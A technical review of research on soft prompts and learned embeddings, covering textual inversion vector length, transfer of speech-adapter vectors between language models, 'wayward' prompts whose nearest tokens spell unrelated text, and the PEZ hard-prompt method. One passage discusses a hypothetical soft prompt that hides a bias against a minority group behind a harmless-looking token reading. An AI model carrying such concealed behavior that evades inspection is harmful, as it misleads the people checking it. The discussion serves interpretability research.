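If an update's length is at most 5, a vector of length 10 can turn by up to 30 degrees in one layer, but a vector of length 200 can turn by only 1.4 degrees. The updates add information from the context to a word's vector, such as the fact that the dog should wear a hat. A very long vector stays almost unchanged through the layers, so it gains very little of this information.

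Increasing a vector's length also obscures the token's position in the sentence. CLIP, a common text encoder for image generators, adds a position vector $q$ to each embedding before the first layer. Because normalization removes overall scale, $\mathrm{Norm}(mu + q)$ equals $\mathrm{Norm}(u + q/m)$ for a vector with direction $u$ and length $m$. Increasing the length from 0.4 to 20 therefore makes the position signal 50 times weaker.

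Kim and colleagues tested both effects. They trained a small classifier to recover a token's position from the output of the first normalization. Its accuracy was 100% on ordinary tokens and nearly zero on vectors from textual inversion. They also found that layers turned textual inversion vectors by an average of 21.33 degrees, compared with 33.52 degrees for learned vectors held to normal length. The position effect depends on the architecture. Many recent language models, including Qwen and Gemma, bring in position inside the attention calculation instead of adding it to the embedding, so a vector's length does not obscure its position.

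Kim and colleagues document that the vectors grow but do not derive why. Two general facts about gradient descent make the growth unsurprising. First, AdamW, the usual optimizer for textual inversion, initially moves every number by about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. At the team's base rate of 0.005, one step moves a vector of 768 numbers by about $0.005 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.14$. That is a third of the length of an ordinary token's vector, and the training ran for 500 steps. Second, once a vector is long, making it longer barely affects the loss, so the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the vector. A perpendicular step always adds length. For example, a perpendicular step of 1 from a vector of length 3 gives a vector of length $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Unless the training includes a penalty on length, little counteracts this growth.

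The starting scale may also account for part of the contrast between Qwen2.5 and Gemma in the speech experiments, though no one has tested this explanation. Token embeddings have an average length of 1.03 in Qwen2.5 and 80.7 in Gemma 2, which multiplies its embeddings by a large constant before the first layer. Growing by a factor of 12.8 therefore adds about 12 units of length in Qwen2.5, while growing by 2% to 12% adds roughly 2 to 10 units in Gemma 2. The absolute changes are much closer than the relative ones.

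### Fixing the length and learning the direction

Kim and colleagues' remedy, directional textual inversion, keeps the learned vector's length fixed at the vocabulary's average and trains only its direction, $v$. Each training step works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the usual image loss with respect to $v$.
2. Add a constant pull toward the direction of an ordinary word for the subject, such as "dog".
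3. Remove the part of the result that points along $v$, since it would only change the length, and scale what is left to a standard size.
4. Take a step, then rescale $v$ to length 1.

The team tested the popular Stable Diffusion XL and two sizes of SANA 1.5, a newer generator that uses Gemma as its text encoder. They scored images from 40 text prompts on how closely each image resembled the subject and how well it followed the prompt. Higher scores are better.

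| Method | Stable Diffusion XL: subject | Prompt | SANA 1.5 (1.6B): subject | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.561 | 0.292 | 0.480 | 0.621 |
| Same vectors, rescaled after training | 0.243 | 0.466 | 0.253 | 0.655 |
| CrossInit, an improved variant | 0.545 | 0.464 | 0.344 | 0.614 |
| Directional textual inversion | 0.450 | 0.522 | 0.479 | 0.744 |

On SANA, directional inversion followed the prompt better with almost no loss in preserving the subject. On Stable Diffusion XL the loss was larger, and CrossInit preserved far more of the subject while following the prompt nearly as well. The pull toward an ordinary word explains some of this loss. Without that pull, directional inversion scored 0.507 for the subject and 0.436 for the prompt, so fixing the length, together with the change of optimizer, had already produced more than half of the improvement in following prompts.

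The rescaled vectors give the best evidence of what a learned vector contains. Shortening the vectors that textual inversion found, without changing their directions, cut the subject score on Stable Diffusion XL by more than half. Training had fitted direction and length together, so direction alone did not adequately describe the subject. The learned vector therefore looks more like a solution tailored to an unusual kind of input than like a new word.

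Vectors trained at normal length behave more like words. Kim and colleagues moved step by step along the sphere between a vector for a particular dog and one for a teapot, and the generator drew teapots with more and more of the dog's features. Linear blends of ordinary textual inversion vectors often gave incoherent images in between. These are selected pictures, not a systematic test, but they suggest that a model's response changes smoothly along at least some paths between embeddings, whereas Patel and colleagues worried that it might change abruptly.

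Other teams have also found reasons to control vector length. *Nemesis* (2024) altered trained prompts in vision-language models one position at a time. Shortening the vectors at certain positions improved performance, and lengthening them could make it worse. Africa and Holmes add a penalty to the training loss, $0.1 \times \max(0, \lVert v \rVert - m)^2$, where $m$ is the median length of a token embedding. A vector at or below the median length adds nothing to the loss, and one that exceeds it by 3 units adds 0.9.

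Long vectors may be less harmful in a language model's soft prompt than in an image generator's text encoder. A prompt that comes before the text cannot take in information from it, whatever the length of the prompt's vectors. Later positions read the prompt through attention, which works on normalized copies, so long vectors do not overwhelm them. This would fit the good transcripts that Qwen2.5 produced from vectors almost 13 times too long. Kielian and colleagues measured an error rate of 5.61% when they fixed the adapter's vectors at length 1, close to the Qwen2.5 average, and 4.30% when they learned one common length during training. However, they changed the normalization before the matrix at the same time, so the outputs' length may not fully explain the difference.

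Vectors that are much too short can be just as damaging. Kielian and colleagues replaced tens of thousands of embeddings in Gemma 3 with vectors that had suitable directions but only 2% of the normal length. The model did no better than guessing on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question. Multiplying all the vectors by the same number restored most of its ability.

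### Carrying words and speech from one model to another

Those replacement vectors came from other language models, which makes it possible to test what a learned vector has in common with words. If a vector expresses a concept that two models share, and does so by its position among the words, then a map from one model's word embeddings to the other's should also work for the vector.

For words, such maps exist. Kielian and colleagues took the 82,663 tokens that Gemma 3 shares with another model, Qwen3-4B, and used 80% of them to fit a matrix $W$ that minimizes

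$$\lVert XW - Y \rVert_F^2$$

where the rows of $X$ are the tokens' embeddings in Qwen3 and the rows of $Y$ are their embeddings in Gemma 3. Then they wrote the mapped vectors into Gemma 3's input table, with the length corrected. Its PIQA accuracy was 77.48%, compared with 78.73% for the unmodified model. Copying the Qwen3 vectors without a map gave 49.40%.

If a vector is a weighted sum of word embeddings, $p = \sum_i w_i e_i$, then a linear map $W$ keeps the weights and changes only the embeddings, $pW = \sum_i w_i (e_i W)$. Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, used this idea to interpret soft prompts, partly to transfer them between models. Such weights nearly always exist, because a vocabulary has many more tokens than the space has dimensions, so finding them for a soft prompt reveals little. The test is whether the sum still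 works when another model's word embeddings replace the originals.

The linear map did not work for the speech vectors. The team trained adapters for one language model, passed the adapters' outputs through the map, and prompted a second language model to transcribe the speech. The table gives results for maps from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, using two speech encoders, OpenAI's Whisper and a smaller one called Moonshine. Word error rates can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of wrong words.

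| What the team fitted the map on | PIQA accuracy with mapped words | Word errors, Whisper vectors | Word errors, Moonshine vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token embeddings | 77.15% | 263.67% | 331.45% |
| Speech transcripts, as text | 54.24% | 374.90% | 394.50% |
| Whisper adapter's outputs | 52.50% | 3.22% | 75.35% |
| Moonshine adapter's outputs | 51.90% | 67.35% | 4.29% |
| Both adapters' outputs | 51.96% | 3.09% | 4.27% |

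In all, Kielian and colleagues tried 113 combinations of map and adapter in which the map had never been fitted on audio. None of the 628,167 attempted transcripts had an error rate below 50%. Adding random noise to the text vectors during fitting, to make the map less dependent on exact word embeddings, did not help.

Some of the failed maps put the speech vectors near words. A least-squares map followed by layer normalization gave them a median nearest-token cosine of 0.42 to 0.63, about the same as for real tokens, but the second model still could not transcribe them. The maps that worked left the vectors far from every word. A likely reason the least-squares map failed is that it is most accurate along the directions in which words vary, while the speech vectors lie mostly in other directions. In Gemma 3, this map put 57.9% of the vectors' summed squared length in the 64 directions that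 words use most, compared with 13.8% for real tokens. Kielian and colleagues caution that such measurements show where inputs lie and do not by themselves explain the failures.

As the team points out, these successes do not show that the two models' input spaces are related. To fit a working map, the team needed recordings with transcripts and had to run gradient descent through the second model, just as they would to train a new adapter for it.

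The results also suggest that very different input vectors can convey the same spoken words to a model. For the same audio frame, two Whisper adapters that differed only in their optimizer settings produced vectors with a median cosine of 0.61. A map fitted on one adapter gave a 3.22% error rate with that adapter and 40.49% with the other. Whisper and Moonshine vectors for the same recordings formed groups with almost no neighbors in common, yet Gemma 2 turned both into largely correct transcripts.

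### Moving task prompts

Researchers first moved actual task prompts between language models in 2022. According to Kielian and colleagues, Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues showed that linear maps fitted on shared embeddings can adapt a soft prompt to another model. Su, Wang and colleagues trained a small network, called a projector, to convert prompts from one model to the other.

A map fitted only on words has no information about the task. If a prompt still works after passing through it, the prompt's relation to words must encode something about the task that both models can use, which would be good evidence for a shared concept. A projector trained on task examples could learn part of the task itself, so its success is weaker evidence unless it also works on prompts for tasks it was not trained on.

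Maps fitted to word embeddings can carry task prompts but fail completely on speech, and two differences may explain this. Engineers often start a task prompt at real token embeddings, so some of each vector may still lie along the directions that words use, whereas the speech adapters began with a random matrix. A task prompt also only has to steer the model toward one kind of behavior, while the speech vectors must specify a new sequence of words every time, so small errors in the map would do more damage to speech.

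A failed transfer is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the map may be at fault. Kielian and colleagues also carried the Qwen3 word embeddings to Gemma 3 with a rotation, which turns the whole space but cannot stretch it. Among tokens not used for fitting, the nearest neighbor of a mapped vector was the correct word 97.59% of the time, almost the same as for least squares (97.80%). Yet PIQA accuracy with the rotated words was 53.86%, barely above guessing. A map can therefore identify a word correctly and still lose its function, even when the models obviously share the concept, as with "apple". A soft prompt that fails to transfer may likewise express a shared concept. Failed transfers of image-model vectors that lie very close to unrelated words are thus suggestive but not conclusive on their own.

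Prompts made of real tokens can be given to any model as text, without mapping vectors from one model's embedding space to another's. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) used a gradient-guided search over tokens to find prompts that make a model respond as it would to a given ordinary prompt. The results often look garbled, but they transfer between models, including closed ones whose gradients were unavailable. Replacing a single token with a placeholder usually changed the output more than the same replacement in the original prompt did, so most of the apparent junk affects the output. Separately trained models can therefore respond similarly to an input that a person cannot understand, and a soft prompt that transfers well might still have no sensible translation.

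## Soft prompts that solve one task and read as another

The vectors of a soft prompt can each lie close to a token of some sentence and still make a model do something the sentence does not describe. Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts that made GPT-2 classify text, while the nearest tokens spelled out an instruction for another task, a random sentence or a line of code. *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models* (Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same for models that generate and recognize images. In both cases the vectors lie outside the vocabulary, but training kept them close to it, so their effect cannot come from an extreme length or a direction far from every word.

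### The waywardness hypothesis

Khashabi and colleagues wanted to know whether a soft prompt has a reading in words that is faithful to the task it solves. Training from different random starts gives different prompts, and their nearest tokens often look irrelevant. The team took this observation to an extreme. Let $P^\star$ be the best soft prompt of $L$ vectors for a task, and let $\ell(P; \mathcal{D})$ be the loss of a prompt $P$ on dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The hypothesis is that for every length $L$, model and dataset there is a small number $\Delta$ such that, for any text $w$ of $L$ tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde{P}$ satisfies

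$$\big|\ell(\tilde{P}; \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}}) - \ell(P^\star; \mathcal{D}^{\text{test}})\big| < \Delta \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{proj}(\tilde{P}) = w$$

where $\mathrm{proj}$ replaces each vector with its nearest token. In words, some prompt is almost as good as the best one and yet spells $w$ exactly, even if $w$ is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it. The hypothesis doesn't say how small $\Delta$ has to be, and it lets $\Delta$ depend on the length, the model and the dataset. Experiments can therefore estimate the gap but can hardly refute the claim outright.

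### Training a prompt to spell something else

To find such prompts, the team added a second term to the ordinary prompt-tuning loss:

$$\ell'(P) = \ell(P; \mathcal{D}) + \frac{\gamma}{L}\,\lVert P - E(w) \rVert^2$$

Here $E(w)$ is the stack of embeddings of the chosen text, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly training pulls each vector toward its word. With $\gamma = 0$, the method is normal prompt tuning. The team mostly used $\gamma = 0.01$, so an average squared displacement of 1 adds 0.01 to the loss. The task loss falls by about the same amount when the probability of a correct answer rises from 90% to 91%, so a vector moves away from its word only if that improves accuracy somewhat.

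The frozen model was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, except in a comparison of model sizes. The team used five classification datasets and 62 target texts. Of these texts, 32 were instructions for other tasks, taken from a collection called Natural Instructions, and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large text corpus. For each combination of dataset and text they trained prompts with three random seeds, which makes 930 runs, each of 2,000 steps. They also trained prompts of the same length without the pull, for comparison. Both kinds started at the embeddings of the target text. (Starting at random common words made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of the prompts without the pull.)

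F1 measured the word overlap between the reading and the target, ignoring punctuation and articles. It combines the share of the prompt's words that appear in the target with the share of the target's words that appear in the prompt. If one word in fourteen is wrong, the overlap is about 93%.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Relative drop | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
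| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | The same, on a five-step scale | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | Which of four topics is a news item about? | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | Is a sentence subjective or objective? | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| TREC | Which of six kinds of answer does a question call for? | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

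On four datasets, the prompts read almost exactly as the unrelated text and lost at most 2% of their accuracy. On TREC, they lost more accuracy and got roughly two words in fourteen wrong. Khashabi and colleagues suspect that effective prompts for TREC are hard to learn.

In all five datasets, prompts lost more accuracy when they spelled an instruction for another task (2.2% on average) than when they spelled a random sentence (0.6%). The wrong instruction may still have had some influence on the model, which the rest of the prompt had to overcome. But in four of the five datasets, the prompts also matched the instructions slightly more closely than they matched the random sentences, and that alone may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

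One of the instructions begins "Write down the conclusion you can reach by combining" and goes on to mention two given facts. Khashabi and colleagues list several prompts that solve AGNews while spelling this instruction, some of them with errors:

| What the nearest tokens spell | Word overlap | Accuracy on AGNews |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction, word for word | 100.0% | 89.2% |
| The same, with a period instead of "and" between the facts | 96.3% | 88.1% |
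| The same, with "Category" instead of "and" | 92.9% | 89.0% |
| The same, with "Messi in" instead of "down the" | 89.7% | 88.8% |

The first prompt makes the model sort news into topics, although someone reading the prompt by its nearest tokens would expect the model to draw conclusions from facts.

Some of the errors fit the task. "Category" suits a sorting task, and a footballer's name could suit sports news. In two prompts for SST-5, the wrong word was "terrible". One of these otherwise spelled a line of code that keeps a number between two limits, and it scored 52.0%, compared with 50.5% for a prompt that spelled the code exactly. So where the pull toward the text was too weak, some vectors moved toward words related to the task instead. But another error in an SST-5 prompt was "GoPro", and a handful of selected examples can't show how often the errors fit the task.

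### Length, model size and true definitions

On SST-2 and AGNews, increasing $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.03 strengthened the pull, which improved the overlap but reduced the accuracy. The overlap could still come close to 100% while the accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Short prompts were harder to keep close to a given text while still solving the task. The team drew sentences of 4, 7, 14, 28 and 56 tokens from the Pile and trained prompts for AGNews. With four tokens, prompts that kept their accuracy had less than 60% overlap with the text, so the hypothesis is poorly supported at that length, at least on this model. From 14 tokens upward, the overlap was nearly perfect and the loss of accuracy was small. In a longer prompt, more vectors contribute to solving the task, so each one probably has to move less.

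Larger models lost less accuracy. On SST-2, requiring an overlap above 98% reduced accuracy by 1.2% in GPT-2 Small, by 0.5% to 0.7% in the Medium and Large versions, and by 0.2% in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

The team wrote five true definitions for each task and repeated the training with prompts held near them. Performance dropped by 1.6% on average, compared with 1.4% for prompts held near irrelevant texts. If the nearest words contributed anything to a prompt's effect, the prompts near true definitions should have done better. The team concluded that "continuous prompts don't relate to the task being solved".

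That conclusion is too strong for the data. The two averages are close only because large differences on individual tasks cancel out. The drop was 0.5% for true definitions and 2.3% for irrelevant texts on TREC, but 4.1% and 1.5% on Subj. Each drop is also measured against prompts without the pull that started at the same text, so it would not reveal a benefit that a true definition gave to both prompts. On AGNews, prompts without the pull reached 91.8% when they started at true definitions and 88.1% when they started at irrelevant texts, although differences in length may have contributed. GPT-2 was also not trained to follow instructions, so even a perfect definition may have been of little use to it. The control shows that nearby words mattered little to GPT-2 once training had adjusted the vectors.

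### Why there is room for another task next to a word

Khashabi and colleagues explain their results in two steps. The first is that many vectors share a nearest token. Let $R$ be the distance from a token's embedding to the closest other token. Any vector less than $R/2$ from the embedding must be more than $R/2$ from every other token, or the two tokens would be less than $R$ apart. So the infinitely many vectors in this ball of radius $R/2$ all project to the same token. The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. A second proposition extends the claim to almost every way of assigning vectors to tokens, but a randomly chosen assignment is unrelated to nearness.

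The proof does not quite cover the experiments, which chose the nearest token by the highest dot product. The dot product is not a distance, and under it a token can have no region. For example, if the embeddings are one-dimensional and lie at −3, 1 and 3, any positive vector has its highest dot product with 3 and any negative vector with −3, so nothing projects to the token at 1. This can't have been a serious problem for the target texts in GPT-2, because the trained prompts projected to nearly all of the words in those texts.

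The second step has to show that small displacements can have large effects, because having infinitely many vectors near a word is not enough. Even a ball a billionth of a unit wide contains infinitely many, but a transformer is a continuous function, so practically all of them would act like the word at the center. Khashabi and colleagues cite theoretical work that found deeper networks can respond to their inputs in more complicated ways. A soft prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can amplify a difference in it. They also cite their own model-size results, but the larger versions of GPT-2 have wider vectors as well as more layers, so those results can't separate the effect of depth from that of width.

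A later paper, *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), provides some evidence for amplification. It looked for the tokens that shift a transformer's embeddings least and found that the impact of such shifts increases through the layers.

Width helps for a simple reason. For a small displacement $\delta$, the loss changes by approximately $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient. If $\delta$ points straight down the gradient, the change has size $\lVert g \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert$. If $\delta$ points in a random direction among $n$ dimensions, the typical change is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. A prompt of 14 vectors in GPT-2 Large has 14 × 1,280 = 17,920 adjustable numbers, so a displacement along the gradient has about 134 times the effect of a random one of the same length. (The same arithmetic helps explain adversarial images, in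 which tiny changes to many pixels fool a classifier.)

This fits what researchers see when they perturb word embeddings without optimizing the change. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), adding Gaussian noise to every token embedding of a question and its answer left the reasoning coherent. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) interpolated between the embeddings of different arithmetic instructions in Qwen3-4B and found that the output changed much more smoothly near a real instruction than between tasks. Small moves away from a word's embedding thus seem to have little effect in most directions, but prompt tuning can search for the few directions in which they have a large one.

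A learned vector near a word can be written as $p = e + \delta$, where $e$ is the word's embedding and $\delta$ is a displacement. Nearest-token projection keeps $e$ and discards $\delta$, the part that training added. This does not show whether $\delta$ exploits the model or activates a concept such as "sort this by topic".

### What prompts built to mislead can show

Khashabi and colleagues trained their prompts to spell the chosen text, so their results show that wayward prompts exist and are easy to find when one looks for them, but not how often ordinary training yields a prompt with a misleading reading. Later papers do not always make this distinction. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026), for example, cites the experiments as evidence that nearest-token projections are "often misleading".

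However these prompts came about, their existence still shows that a method that looks only at the nearest tokens cannot always identify a prompt's task. The team used each text for all five tasks, so one prompt can sort news and another grade film reviews while the nearest tokens of both spell the same sentence. The method gets the same input for both prompts and has to give the same answer, which cannot be right for both. This does not rule out methods that use the vectors themselves, such as asking the model to describe them.

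Ordinary training usually seems to fail by producing an uninformative reading. Zhang and colleagues found that most learned vectors stay nearest to their starting token, even when nothing in training pulls them toward any text. A prompt that starts as an irrelevant sentence may well still read as that sentence after training, even if nobody intends to mislead. A user who receives only the finished prompt cannot discount this reading, because they don't know the starting text.

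Khashabi and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company sells a soft prompt that makes a model rank résumés by qualifications. By design or by accident, the prompt also puts a minority group at a disadvantage. To reassure its customers, the company shows them the tokens nearest to the prompt, which spell out a harmless definition of the task. The customers test the prompt on a few résumés, none from the affected group, and do not notice the bias.

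The team did not build such a prompt. Their experiments make one plausible by showing that a benign reading reduces accuracy very little, but a bias that affects only some inputs is a different training target from the tasks they tested. Customers who have the vectors could also replace them with the text they supposedly represent and compare the rankings. In the experiments with irrelevant texts, this swap would have exposed the prompt immediately, because a model told to combine facts wouldn't sort news. The swap would be less decisive here because the harmless definition might produce similar rankings for most applicants. Customers would have to include members of the affected group to see the difference.

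Khashabi and colleagues expect the same problem in related searches. Attempts to train prompts that are both effective and readable may produce fluent text unrelated to the prompts' effect. Similarly, if someone uses gradients to find an input that makes a question-answering model output "Joe Biden", the input will probably not describe him.

### Image models and a strict limit on distance

Khashabi and colleagues' loss penalizes a soft prompt's distance from the text but doesn't limit it. Trabucco and colleagues set a limit, so their experiment tests more directly whether a small displacement is enough.

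They used three models that take text as input. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images, OWL-v2 finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them, and a version of CLIP trained on filtered data assigns pictures to classes. They took ten concepts, such as a cat, a sombrero or a particular duck toy, from each of four standard image datasets, with eight training images per concept. They then trained new word embeddings for each concept, starting from ten different anchors, which are ordinary words, usually the names of the ten concepts in the same dataset. When a name was not a single token, they used a close substitute, such as "hat" for "sombrero".

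During training, the vector $v$ had to satisfy

$$\frac{\lVert v - e_a \rVert}{\min_{w \neq a} \lVert e_w - e_a \rVert} \le \delta$$

where $e_a$ is the anchor's embedding and the denominator is the distance from the anchor to its closest neighbor in the vocabulary. Whenever a gradient step took the vector outside this ball, the procedure moved it back to the surface. With limits of $\delta$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, three models, 40 concepts and ten anchors, there were 4,800 trained embeddings.

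Performance rose with the limit up to $\delta = 0.5$ and then leveled off, on all three models and all four datasets. This limit corresponds to the ball in Khashabi and colleagues' proof, within which the anchor is certain to be the nearest token. The vectors could therefore reach their best performance without leaving the anchor's region. In one example, Stable Diffusion draws a vase although the nearest token is "cat".

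The anchor's meaning made no visible difference. At $\delta = 0.5$, vectors near an unrelated word performed as well as vectors near the concept's name. In several cases, vectors near different words made Stable Diffusion produce almost identical images. Trabucco and colleagues call this "fracturing" because the vectors for one concept are scattered all over the embedding space. They compare the displacements to adversarial attacks on the text encoder, the part of each model that processes the prompt.

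The score for generated images is rather lenient, because a separate CLIP model only had to pick the right concept from the ten in the dataset. An image could count as correct without looking much like the training pictures. Half the distance to the nearest token is enough to produce a recognizable vase, but it may not be enough to reproduce a particular one.

Ordinary textual inversion produces very long vectors, but Trabucco and colleagues got recognizable concepts while keeping the vectors much shorter. The extra length therefore seems to be a side effect of unrestricted training, at least for broad categories.

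### The late layers

To see where in the text encoder the change happens, the team stopped the encoder partway through and had Stable Diffusion generate images from the intermediate output. For a vector trained to mean "sombrero" near the anchor "strawberry", stopping early produced strawberries, and the sombrero appeared only toward the end of the 24 layers. They also mapped the encoder's summary of the prompt in two dimensions at layers 1, 8, 16 and 24. The points clustered by anchor up to layer 16 and by learned concept at layer 24. The other two models showed the same pattern.

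Trabucco and colleagues think this distinguishes the learned vectors from ordinary words. The early strawberries suggest that the cut-off encoder can still convey a plain word. But such maps mainly show the largest differences between points, so a small displacement will look minor at first, whatever it means. All the information about the sombrero must already be in the input, because nothing else distinguishes this prompt from one that contains the real word "strawberry". The layers then amplify it. We would expect late separation from any small displacement with a large effect, so it doesn't show whether the model processes the result as a concept.

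### Transfer between the image models

Trabucco and colleagues also tried to transfer their vectors between models, using linear maps fitted on more than 40,000 shared tokens. They tested the maps on the anchor words, which are ordinary words they had left out of the fitting. In nearly all cases, the mapped embeddings of these words worked almost as well as the second model's own.

The learned vectors held within $\delta < 1$ typically performed poorly in a new model. Another 1,200 vectors, trained with no limit on $\delta$, did somewhat better. For each pair of tasks, the table gives the best result on any of the four datasets, as a share of the result from vectors trained directly for the second task.

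| Trained for | Used for generation | Used for detection | Used for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | – | 28% (ImageNet) | 59% (COCO) |
| Detection | 30% (PASCAL) | – | 26% (COCO) |
| Classification | 84% (PASCAL) | 28% (ImageNet) | – |

A more flexible map, a small neural network with 4,096 hidden units, did slightly worse than the linear one.

Trabucco and colleagues used a control to show that small displacements alone do not break the transfer. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number of the anchor embeddings and mapped the result. The noisy words transferred nearly as well as the clean ones. The noise was not negligible, since its length in 768 dimensions is about $0.01 \times \sqrt{768} \approx 0.28$, while ordinary tokens in the encoder that Kim and colleagues examined have a length of about 0.4. Trabucco and colleagues conclude that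 the learned vectors fail to transfer mainly because they are adversarial.

However, the control supports a narrower claim. The map can distort or erase a random displacement and the test still succeeds, because the word remains. But a learned displacement contains everything that distinguishes a sombrero from a strawberry, so the map has to preserve it accurately. The embedding tables are only moderately similar (they score 0.51 to 0.76 on a standard measure, where 1 means the same structure), so the map's error on a typical word could easily be as large as the displacement. A fairer control would move an anchor part of the way toward another real word, by the length of a learned displacement, and check whether that shift has the same effect after mapping.

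A purely adversarial account also has trouble explaining the 84% figure. Vectors trained to classify common things like cats and trains could often make Stable Diffusion draw them. Only one anchor in ten was already the right word, which is far too few to explain the result. This kind of transfer failed for specific objects, such as a particular toy. A classifier only has to tell a concept from the alternatives, so its vectors may never have contained the finer details. With no limit on distance, some prompt tuning seems to find directions that different models share, at least for broad categories. Near an unrelated anchor, it apparently finds directions that only one model responds to, or that a linear map can't transfer.

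### Newer language models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Khashabi and colleagues' test on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The largest model in the original experiments was GPT-2 XL. Some recent work studies closely related questions.

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests its object-finding prompts on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B by replacing each prompt vector with the nearest text token. On six of eight datasets, the model still did better than with no prompt and kept about a third of the original prompts' improvement. On the other two, it did worse than with no prompt. Most of the effect therefore came from the part of the vectors that this replacement discards. The remaining third is hard to interpret because the vectors had started at the token for a blank space and the baseline had no extra token, so merely inserting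 a spacer between the picture and the question may have helped.

Some of what these prompts encode evidently also carries over between related models without any map. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the prompts raised its average score from 9.9 to 10.7, compared with 14.7 on the original model. They helped on 13 of 20 datasets and hurt on seven.

Readable instructions can also improve a language model's answers while having nothing to do with the questions. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for such prompts in *Spurious Prompts*. A language model wrote candidates about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. The best ones served as seeds for three further rounds. On seven benchmarks, the resulting prompts raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-27B to 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for an optimizer that was free to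 write about the task and 60.1% for the best of seven general-purpose prompts. On three smaller models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, the unrelated prompts came close to the best alternative but did not beat it.

These prompts had less to do than Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts, because the user's question already stated the task and the prompts still included an instruction to answer it directly. On Qwen3.5-27B, a single unrelated prompt for all seven benchmarks did just as well (73.3%), which suggests that the prompts affect how that model answers in general rather than covertly describing each task. Batorski and colleagues also found prompts that made models favor the first answer option, usually more strongly than a direct command did, but they had told the generator to use themes of "primacy", so those prompts were not entirely unrelated. Even so, the benchmark improvements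 show that a prompt's effect can differ from its meaning even when the input is the kind a model was trained on, so waywardness alone is weak evidence that soft prompts depend on unfamiliar inputs.

It is hard to predict how a modern language model would do in the original test. It follows written instructions far better than GPT-2 did, so a prompt held near the instruction for another task would have to counteract a stronger tendency to follow that instruction, and accuracy might fall further. But larger GPT-2 models lost less accuracy when the prompt was made to read as an unrelated text, and today's models are much larger than GPT-2 XL.

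## Training prompts to stay close to real words

If every vector in a learned prompt must be a real token embedding, the tokens fully specify the prompt, without small displacements from the embeddings that could change its effect. Such prompts usually perform worse than soft prompts, and they can still be gibberish. A looser constraint, which allows weighted averages of token embeddings, reduces performance only slightly in some experiments and improves it in others.

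### The PEZ algorithm

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, an algorithm that finds hard prompts by gradient descent. PEZ keeps a continuous vector for each position in the prompt, but the frozen model receives only real tokens.

1. Fill the prompt $P$ with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens.
2. Make a copy, $P' = \mathrm{proj}(P)$, in which the nearest token embedding replaces each vector.
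3. Run the frozen model on some training examples with $P'$ as the prompt, and compute the gradient of the loss at $P'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the continuous vectors, $P \leftarrow P - \gamma \nabla \mathcal{L}(P')$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate. Return to step 2.
5. After the last update, project $P$ once more and output the tokens.

A small example shows how this differs from projecting a finished soft prompt. Suppose the embeddings are one-dimensional, with one token at 0 and another at 1. The loss is 2 at the first token, 1 at the second, and 0.1 at 0.4. Ordinary prompt tuning finds 0.4, but the low loss there does not indicate which token is better. Projecting 0.4 to the nearest token gives the one at 0, which has the higher loss of the two.

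Some earlier methods project after every step and discard the continuous value, which can also leave the search stuck at its starting token. If each step has length 0.1, a step from 0 leads to 0.1, which projects back to 0, and the next step starts from 0 again. PEZ keeps the 0.1, so after six such steps the continuous value is 0.6 and the model receives the token at 1. The gradient there may push the value back, so PEZ can alternate between the two tokens. But it tries both as real inputs, and Wen and colleagues kept the prompts that did best on held-out examples. They took the idea of keeping the continuous value from methods for training networks whose weights can only have a few values, such as −1 and 1.

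PEZ was tested on GPT-2 Large. The PEZ prompts in the table were trained with a small extra term that favors fluent text. This term made almost no difference to accuracy.

| Test | No learned prompt | PEZ | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% |
| AGNews (news topics), two training examples per class | 58.3% | 70.9% | 74.9% |
| AGNews, four training examples per class | 58.3% | 74.2% | 79.9% |

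PEZ achieved between 58% and 76% of the soft prompt's improvement. On the same model and film reviews, Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts scored 91.9%, even though their nearest words spelled out irrelevant texts. The setups differ in detail, but keeping a prompt near words seems to reduce performance much less than requiring it to consist of words.

The ten-token PEZ prompts for classification were not coherent English. Many of the three-token prompts trained on a few news items made no sense, but many others were coherent, and some contained relevant words such as "BBC". PEZ prompts also worked on other models. One set raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a Meta model, on SST-2 from 58.7% to 72.4%.

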